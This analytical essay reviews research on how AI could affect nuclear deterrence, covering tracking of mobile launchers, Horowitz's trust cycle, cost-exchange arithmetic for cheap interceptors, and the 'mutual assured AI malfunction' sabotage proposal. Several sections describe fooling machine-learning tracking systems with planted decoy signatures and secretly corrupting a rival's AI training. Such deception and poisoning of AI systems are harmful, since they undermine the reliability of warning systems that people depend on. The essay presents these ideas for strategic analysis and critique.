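In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) made an early case that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. In May and June 2017, they held three workshops of 15 to 19 people with specialists in AI and nuclear security, and asked them to look ahead to 2040.

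The participants disagreed about whether AI could enable a state to find and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One subgroup, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes while a second learns to spot them. This subgroup thought that most machine-learning software could be fooled, so states would be able to keep their launchers hidden.

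Geist and Lohn sorted the views they heard into three camps:

- **Complacents** thought the technical problems, such as scarce data and decoys, were too hard for AI to change much by 2040.
- **Alarmists** thought AI would upset the nuclear balance, and that a tracking system could do so merely by seeming effective.
- **Subversionists** concentrated on deceiving the AI. A state that knew it could fool a tracking system would feel safer, but an attacker that thought it could fool a warning system might strike.

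The workshops are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how many experts held each view. Geist and Lohn report no votes, and they suspect that Complacents were underrepresented because the AI engineers who came were unusually interested in safety.

They also suggest that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. A nearly working system could tempt its owner to attack and frighten its rival, while leaving both unsure of the result. But a system that clearly worked would leave the rival open to attack or blackmail, so it would be less dangerous only if the rival could adapt before the owner took advantage.

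Geist and Lohn's main real-world example is Russia. Around 2000, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn think fear that the United States could track the mobile missiles helped to change this plan and led Russia to invest in Sarmat, a large missile whose silo would be unlikely to survive an attack without active defences. If they are right, fear of a capability that had not been shown to work pushed Russia towards launching under attack. The evidence is only suggestive, because Russia also wanted Sarmat to overcome missile defences, and it still relies heavily on mobile launchers.

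### AI as a source of fog

Geist has since put more weight on deception. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that the hider has better data than the seeker. The hider knows everything about its own forces and can train software on them, while the seeker has only what its sensors pick up, including data the hider has planted. The hider could send out decoy signals and also add the flaws of a fake to its genuine signals, so that software built to reject fakes would reject the real launchers.

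In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe. Geist also doubts that computers can lift the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders fight. One of the two reasons, as Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, is that some of the data will be wrong. Software needs a theory of which data to distrust, and it cannot draw that theory from the same doubtful data.

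The other reason is that the computation required can grow beyond what any computer can do. If three satellite passes each show the same ten identical lorries, there are about 13 trillion ways to link the sightings into ten tracks. With 20 lorries, there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Programs avoid checking them all by discarding unlikely combinations and accepting an approximate answer. Lin points out that this may be good enough, since the worst cases may never arise in practice. The mathematics therefore does not prove that tracking a hundred launchers is impossible, though a defender would try to create the worst cases.

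Militaries are already pursuing such methods. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes rapid development and use of generative AI to imitate radar, acoustic and heat signatures, including false material meant for other machines.

Greater uncertainty about an opponent's forces would make a disarming strike harder to plan, but it would not necessarily make either side less anxious. Geist and Blumenthal expected "a more jittery world", in which each side knows that it cannot see what the other is hiding. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, suggests that lasting uncertainty could encourage arms races and aggressive spying while making a first strike less tempting.

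Deception can protect a state's ability to retaliate by hiding its launchers, but it can also make a first strike more attractive by hiding an attack. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* quotes his prediction that states will seek security by "impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". A state that did this too broadly could damage the warning systems its rival uses to confirm that no attack is coming. According to the review, the book gives no specific recommendations for arms control or crisis management.

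### Horowitz's cycle of trust

Horowitz thinks the alarming and the reassuring predictions about AI could both be right, at different times. He describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology:

1. **Overconfidence.** People think the technology works better than it does. This is when automation bias is most likely, and when Horowitz sees the greatest danger to stability.
2. **Distrust.** The technology improves, but disappointments or accidents have made people doubt it. They may then ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.
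3. **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

His example of distrust comes from the American Civil War, when Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles even though faster-firing designs were mature. In a more recent survey, soldiers preferred air support from piloted aircraft over drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

Horowitz does not expect every technology to follow this path. Some improve steadily without a wave of hype, and an early accident can delay adoption. A little distrust may be useful in missile warning because it guards against automation bias. In research with Lauren Kahn, he found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence, so training could shorten the dangerous stage. He thinks the worst case is software that is good enough to excite a military but still unreliable,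 and that much faster or much slower progress would be safer.

The theory is weakest at its last stage. People learn how far to trust a navigation app because they find out the same day whether it was right. A nuclear warning system may run for decades without facing a real attack, and its developers may replace the software several times in that time. Officers could learn how far to trust the system in routine work and still trust it too much or too little to detect an attack.

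### Why the dangers may be overstated

Horowitz observes that many of the frightening scenarios require governments to act against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation, so they have little reason to hand a launch decision to a machine. Militaries want their systems to work, and they test them. Software might also reduce the mistakes that tired or frightened people make.

He also doubts that better tracking would make a disarming strike practical. He argues that even uncrewed nuclear weapons might add to stability if they let a state with a small force keep some of it out of an attacker's reach for months. He expects most states to reject them for fear of losing control, but concedes that Russia is a major exception.

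Self-interest is a strong safeguard against deliberately automating launch, but a weaker one against gradual dependence on software in warning and planning, because a military can want a system to work and still be wrong about whether it does. In 2003, for example, American crews operating Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft.

### Do confident states take fewer risks?

Horowitz's main prediction is that, other things being equal, the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first hour of a war may accept the risk of an unreliable machine because it reacts faster, but that speed is of little benefit to a state that expects to be able to retaliate.

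The United States fits the prediction well. Its submarines give it the most secure deterrent of the three, it has promised to keep a human in the loop, and its documented uses of AI in nuclear forces are mostly in support roles.

Russia fits this pattern if confidence means how secure its leaders feel. Fear of decapitation led Moscow to build Perimeter, and fear of missile defence helped to produce Poseidon. But Russia's large arsenal makes it look secure to most outsiders. Horowitz partly attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional weakness, a cause separate from these fears.

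China is the hardest case for this prediction. For decades its ability to retaliate was the least certain of the three, yet it stored its warheads apart from its missiles and let only its top leaders authorize a launch. Its interest in faster warning has grown while its arsenal has become larger and harder to destroy, the reverse of what the prediction suggests. A defender of Horowitz could reply that American sensors and interceptors also improved, so China's confidence that it could retaliate may have fallen anyway. Outsiders have no measure of that confidence good enough to settle the question.

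Three countries are also too few to show whether low confidence in the deterrent or autocracy is the cause. Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may be drawn to automation, and both of the less confident states are autocracies. The Modern War Institute essay quotes North Korea's 2022 statement that a nuclear strike would be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, but a weak second strike and an autocratic government could each explain that equally well. A democracy that lost confidence in its deterrent, or an autocracy that gained it, would be better evidence.

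Researchers could disprove the prediction only if they measured confidence separately from AI policy and decided beforehand which uses of AI counted as dangerous. To measure confidence, they might use leaders' private assessments, where archives have released them. The prediction would look wrong if confident states were the first to automate launch or remove human checks on warnings, or if states that lost confidence became no more willing to do so. The three-stage cycle is harder to refute because its supporters could attribute any refusal to use AI to distrust and any accident to overconfidence, unless someone had measured how well the software worked.

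### Faster conventional war

AI may put pressure on nuclear decisions even if it is not used in nuclear systems. Militaries want software that finds targets, coordinates forces and advises commanders faster than an enemy can react. Horowitz describes the fear that leaders could be losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might prepare by adopting launch on warning or delegating authority in advance. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition instead of deliberate thought.

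He replies that nuclear war plans already deal with conventional defeat and short deadlines. A government that lost a fleet in a day instead of a month would still have its submarines and mobile missiles, so it would not have to fire them that day. Software also cannot speed up everything, and an invasion fleet would still need hours to cross the Taiwan Strait.

This reply shows that planners have thought about defeat, but their answer may be to use nuclear weapons early. Lieber and Press expect some losing states to do that, and a faster defeat would make them do it sooner. The reply is also weaker if conventional attacks destroy nuclear forces during the war. A state with 50 launchers that lost three a day would have ten left after about 13 days. If it lost nine a day, it would have ten left in less than five days, with much less time to negotiate. Horowitz accepts that shared nuclear and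 conventional command systems complicate his argument.

Geist and Lohn found that such attacks would depend heavily on how far away the weapons were launched. In a RAND model, covering one moving launcher took three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads from submarine-launched missiles with a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work. A threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe than a nuclear threat, so a country that had them could use it to force concessions in a crisis, but it could also provoke the nuclear launch it hoped to prevent.

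### Correcting false beliefs

Confidence-building measures are steps rivals take to avoid a war neither wants, and are usually less formal than arms control treaties. The simplest is dialogue. China and the United States could use the AI safety channel they agreed on in September 2026 to explain which nuclear tasks they will not give to software. Horowitz also favours a shared commitment to keep launch decisions under human control while still allowing AI in early warning. He expects the states least sure of their second strike, whose restraint would matter most, to be the most reluctant to join.

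Notifying the other side could help after an accident. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he thinks slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. If an American underwater drone strayed towards a Chinese submarine base, for example, the United States could report the fault to China at once. China would still have trouble checking the explanation, because outside observers cannot tell how much of a drone's behaviour its software controlled.

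Limits on deployment rely less on trust, because inspectors can count missiles at a base far more easily than they can examine software. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements not to base weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h from 1,000 km away would take about 67 minutes to arrive. In that time a launcher moving at 40 km/h could get up to 44 km away, however well it was being tracked when the missile was fired. But the United States would be unlikely to accept such a limit near China's coast, because it would want the same missiles there to defend Taiwan. Missiles on submarines could also evade the limit.

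The Modern War Institute essay recommends that American officials make fewer sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, a step that needs no agreement. This is difficult because such claims can help win budgets and frighten opponents.

Reassurance also has to be very convincing. In the example of A and B, B would go back to waiting only if it thought the chance that A's tracking worked was below 1%. A could reveal failed tests to persuade B, but this would show B which methods of hiding succeed, and A may prefer B to stay worried. B could try to convince A that its missiles would survive, but the best proof would be to explain how it hides them. Better deception makes both kinds of reassurance harder, since each side could suspect the other of staging its evidence.

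Horowitz thinks the easiest measures would be those that improve safety without improving capability. His example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but he says it is unclear what the AI equivalent would be. Geist and Lohn raise the bolder possibility that a state could give its rival a copy of the program that advises its own leaders on escalation. The rival could then see that the program was not built to recommend a surprise attack. But it could also look for ways to deceive the program, or learn exactly how far it could go before the program advised retaliation.

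## Whether a large lead in AI would change the balance

Most of the reasons for expecting nuclear forces to survive AI assume that the threatened state has time to adapt. China can put netting over its roads and Russia can add decoys to its missiles, but only if they respond before the threat is complete. A country far ahead in AI might design and build satellites, interceptors and drones faster than its rival could respond. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that cheap engineering would make weapons cheap, because materials, factories and tests also take money and time. Very rapid AI progress would strengthen the argument, and a rival's fear of such progress could cause a crisis long before the weapons existed.

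### From cheaper engineering to a disarming strike

Pimpale makes the most detailed public case. It has four premises:

1. AI will automate most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military hardware.
2. This will make the hardware about ten times cheaper.
3. Defeating an extra nuclear weapon will then cost less than building one.
4. The leading country will complete several large programmes by the mid-2030s, before its rival can restore its ability to retaliate.

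The programmes include satellites that look for mobile launchers and submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale estimates that a country could complete them two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI. He thinks only China and the United States could attempt them, and is unsure which would be ahead. Russia, which has no large AI industry, appears in his scenario mainly as a target.

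He also thinks better accuracy could make a first strike politically easier. A 1986 study that he cites estimated that fallout from half-megaton explosions on American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. He calculates that if warheads landed within 10 to 15 metres of a silo, a yield of 0.3 kilotons would be enough to destroy it, and the attack might kill tens of thousands of people. But warheads this small are suitable only if the attacker knows where the targets are. Against a mobile launcher, a 0.3-kiloton warhead has about a seventh of the destructive radius of a 100-kiloton one, so covering the same open ground would take about 48 times as many. An attacker who wanted few casualties would have to hit the launchers in their garrisons or track them almost perfectly.

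### What a $100,000 interceptor would buy

The **cost-exchange ratio** compares what one side pays to defeat an extra weapon with what the other side pays to build it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so missile defence costs $10 for every $1 the opponent spends. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the opponent had no such help, missile defence would cost 10 cents for every $1 the opponent spent.

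That is a hundredfold fall in price, but his general forecast is a tenfold fall, which would only make the two sides' costs equal. The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop each missile and is always in the right place. The table relaxes these assumptions but keeps the price of a missile at $1 million.

| Case | Interceptors needed per missile | Cost of defence for each $1 spent on missiles |
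|---|---|---|
| $10 million interceptor, one shot | 1 | $10 |
| $100,000 interceptor, one shot | 1 | $0.10 |
| $100,000 interceptor, two shots | 2 | $0.20 |
| Two shots at each of ten objects (one warhead and nine convincing decoys) | 20 | $2 |
| Two shots from orbit, with most satellites out of position | 780 | $78 |

The last row uses the Congressional Budget Office's ratio of 780 orbiting interceptors per missile and leaves out launch costs. Pimpale assumes that each interceptor weighs a tonne and that launch prices will fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, so launching an interceptor would cost as much as building it. With launch costs included, the defence would cost $156 for every $1.

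The $1 million missile is only an illustration, and a real one also needs a launcher. If it sat in a silo costing $21 million, the price Pimpale gives for an American interceptor silo, the ratio would fall to about $7 of defence for every $1 of offence. If a first strike then destroyed 95% of the extra silos before their missiles launched, the interceptors would face only one missile in twenty, and defence would cost about 35 cents for every $1 of offence, not counting the weapons used in the strike.

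Cheap interceptors therefore help most when the first strike already works well. The threatened state could push the ratio back to about $7 by launching its silo missiles on warning, but that would raise the risk of starting a war over a false alarm.

### How much of the cost AI can remove

Pimpale bases his case for cheaper hardware partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and making and launching the products 31–51%. If m is the share of the cost that AI cannot reduce, and AI makes everything else k times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of

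1 / [m + (1 − m)/k]

If AI made research and administration free but left production costs unchanged, rockets would still cost a third to a half as much as they do now. A tenfold saving would be possible only if production made up less than 10% of the current cost, and a hundredfold saving only if it made up less than 1%.

Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. The manufacturer has to recover its design and testing costs from a small number of sales.

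But mass production would solve much of that problem without AI. A $10 billion design programme adds about $227 million to the cost of each interceptor if a country builds 44, but only $100,000 if it builds 100,000. A rival with large factories could make the same saving. Pimpale himself suspects that, without AI, a company like SpaceX could build today's American ground-based interceptor for about a quarter of its $70 million price.

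He expects AI to reduce the price of an interceptor to about $3 million, but the silo would still cost about $21 million because most of its cost is manual labour and materials. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than a fourfold reduction. Putting several interceptors in each silo would lower the cost per interceptor.

Pimpale's most doubtful figure is the cost of interceptors in orbit. He puts 100,000 of them at about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $22 million each, which would bring the total to $2.2 trillion. Pimpale starts from a much lower 1988 estimate for an American system called Brilliant Pebbles, which works out at $0.9–1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. The United States never built that system, so nobody knows whether the estimate was realistic.

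The evidence for the first premise is much stronger for software than for hardware. Pimpale wrote in 2026 that AI could complete hour-long programming tasks about 80% of the time, and expected it to handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. By December 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved famous open problems in mathematics, although Pimpale had reported a common view that AI lacked the creativity for such research.

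A computer can check a proof or run a program within minutes, but engineers have to build and fire a rocket motor to find out whether it works. Pimpale says current models are poor at the physical and visual reasoning that hardware design requires. He expects AI companies to fix this with better training data, which is plausible given the speed of progress in other fields. He gives no example of AI making a missile or satellite ten times cheaper.

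Testing and factory construction also limit how much time AI can save. Suppose a programme needs six years of design and four years of tests and factory construction. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the programme would still take 4.6 years. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck, and that factories depend on unwritten practical knowledge. Better simulations could replace some tests, but a leader planning a first strike would have good reason to insist on real ones.

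### What a rival could do in the meantime

Pimpale expects an effective missile defence to take three to five years to build and accepts that nobody could disguise it. This creates a conflict within his scenario, because the strike is most likely to succeed as a surprise in peacetime, but building the interceptors needed to stop the surviving missiles would give years of warning.

In that time, a threatened state could adopt countermeasures such as netting, decoys and faster-burning missiles. These do not require the best AI, and some would take only months. Pimpale replies that the leader could counter each one faster than the rival could think of new ones. That may be true of software, but if the answer is a new kind of satellite, the leader has to build and launch it, and the rival can add more netting in the meantime.

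The rival could also catch up in AI. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If that gap stayed the same, China would have equally good AI engineers long before the United States finished a three-year construction programme. Chinese spies might steal a finished model, and Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this.

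Pimpale thinks the gap could widen because governments will guard AI secrets more closely and because better AI speeds up AI research. A stolen model would also be less useful to a country with too few chips to run it on a large scale. His argument therefore depends less on how good AI becomes than on whether one country can stay years ahead.

### If AI progress becomes very fast

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how such a lead might arise. Suppose a country had an AI that could do world-class AI research 100 times as fast as a person, and ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A seven-month lead would then equal almost six years of progress at the earlier pace.

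Winter-Levy and Lalwani's sceptical case assumes slower progress, and they concede that faster progress could change their conclusion. In their 80,000 Hours interview, they say that dangerous "windows of vulnerability" would open whenever one country's AI advantage grew faster than its rival could adapt. They think governments should prepare for this even if it seems unlikely.

They still see reasons for deterrence to hold. AI would not change the laws of physics, and a military would need time to test a new capability, rewrite its plans and rehearse thousands of steps. A president would also weigh a familiar catastrophe, nuclear retaliation, against the much vaguer danger of losing an AI race. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet struggle to make the North do anything it strongly opposes.

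Slow institutions in the leading state offer the threatened state only limited protection, because its own institutions may be slow too, as the Soviet navy's were in the Cold War. Fast progress in AI is most dangerous where the leader can use it without building new hardware, such as by running better software on data from existing satellites. Fast progress would help much less with interceptors, which the leader would still have to manufacture and launch by the thousand.

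### How a lagging state might react

A state that expected to lose its deterrent could respond before it knew whether it was right. Its simplest response would be to build more missiles and keep them on higher alert. Pimpale thinks this would work at first but become unaffordable if the leader's costs kept falling. The table above suggests that reaching that point could take a long time, since most realistic cases still favour the side building missiles. But higher alert would raise the risk of accidental war from the start.

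A desperate state could build bombs designed to produce long-lasting fallout and place them on its own territory, where no interceptor could stop them. Pimpale thinks the threat might deter even a far more advanced enemy, although the fallout would do much more harm to the country that set them off than to its enemy.

A treaty would be safer, but the leading country would have little reason to sign one that only helped its rival. It would expect its bargaining position to improve each year and would demand concessions that reflected this. It could also break its promises once it was stronger. Pimpale suggests it could offer collateral, such as advanced weapon designs or AI models that its rival would receive if the leading country cheated.

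The lagging state could instead attack the data centres behind its rival's lead. This would only work early, because it would slow the training of new models but do little about weapons already built. A government would therefore have to act while still unsure how serious the threat was.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues propose turning this temptation into deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that might give it lasting dominance, so none would attempt one. The breakthroughs they say could create such dominance include AI that exposes submarines, locates every mobile launcher or makes missile defence work.

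A state would begin by spying on an AI project, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its computers or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and attacks on other targets last. Hendrycks and colleagues think a project could not easily protect itself. Putting a large data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still reach it.

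To make the arrangement safer, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They compare a promise not to fortify data centres to the 1972 treaty in which the Soviet Union and the United States limited missile defences to preserve mutual vulnerability.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival may never find an obvious moment to act. Sabotage might also fail, and the victim could respond with force. They note that the 2018 American nuclear review suggested the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A reader defending the proposal replied in the comments that fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems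 could serve as a red line, since it would probably take months and rivals could detect it.

Detection may be harder than that reply assumes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a real advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly. As with missile warning, a government that became more sensitive to signs of an advance would be more likely to act on a false alarm.

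In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the proposal's chance of success, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligent American AI to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they illustrate how the proposal could fail even if each step were more likely than not.

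The greatest nuclear danger comes from missile strikes on data centres. Pimpale points out that many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and that warning systems cannot tell whether an approaching ballistic missile is nuclear. A conventional strike on those data centres could look like an attempt to kill the president. Better cybersecurity could increase this danger. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals would have only the threat of missile strikes left.

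Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. An Iranian news agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain site for its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The strikes caused outages at banks and other businesses, but it is unknown whether they affected American military computing.

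Iran's strikes show that data centres are easy to damage and that a state at war may attack them. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would bomb the United States in peacetime to stop an AI project, because Iran was already under American and Israeli attack and the buildings it hit were in countries without nuclear weapons.

Some analysts want to make a lead in AI less frightening to rivals instead of threatening to destroy it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop. Their approach resembles second-strike capability,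 since a country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. But it conflicts with the sabotage proposal, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.
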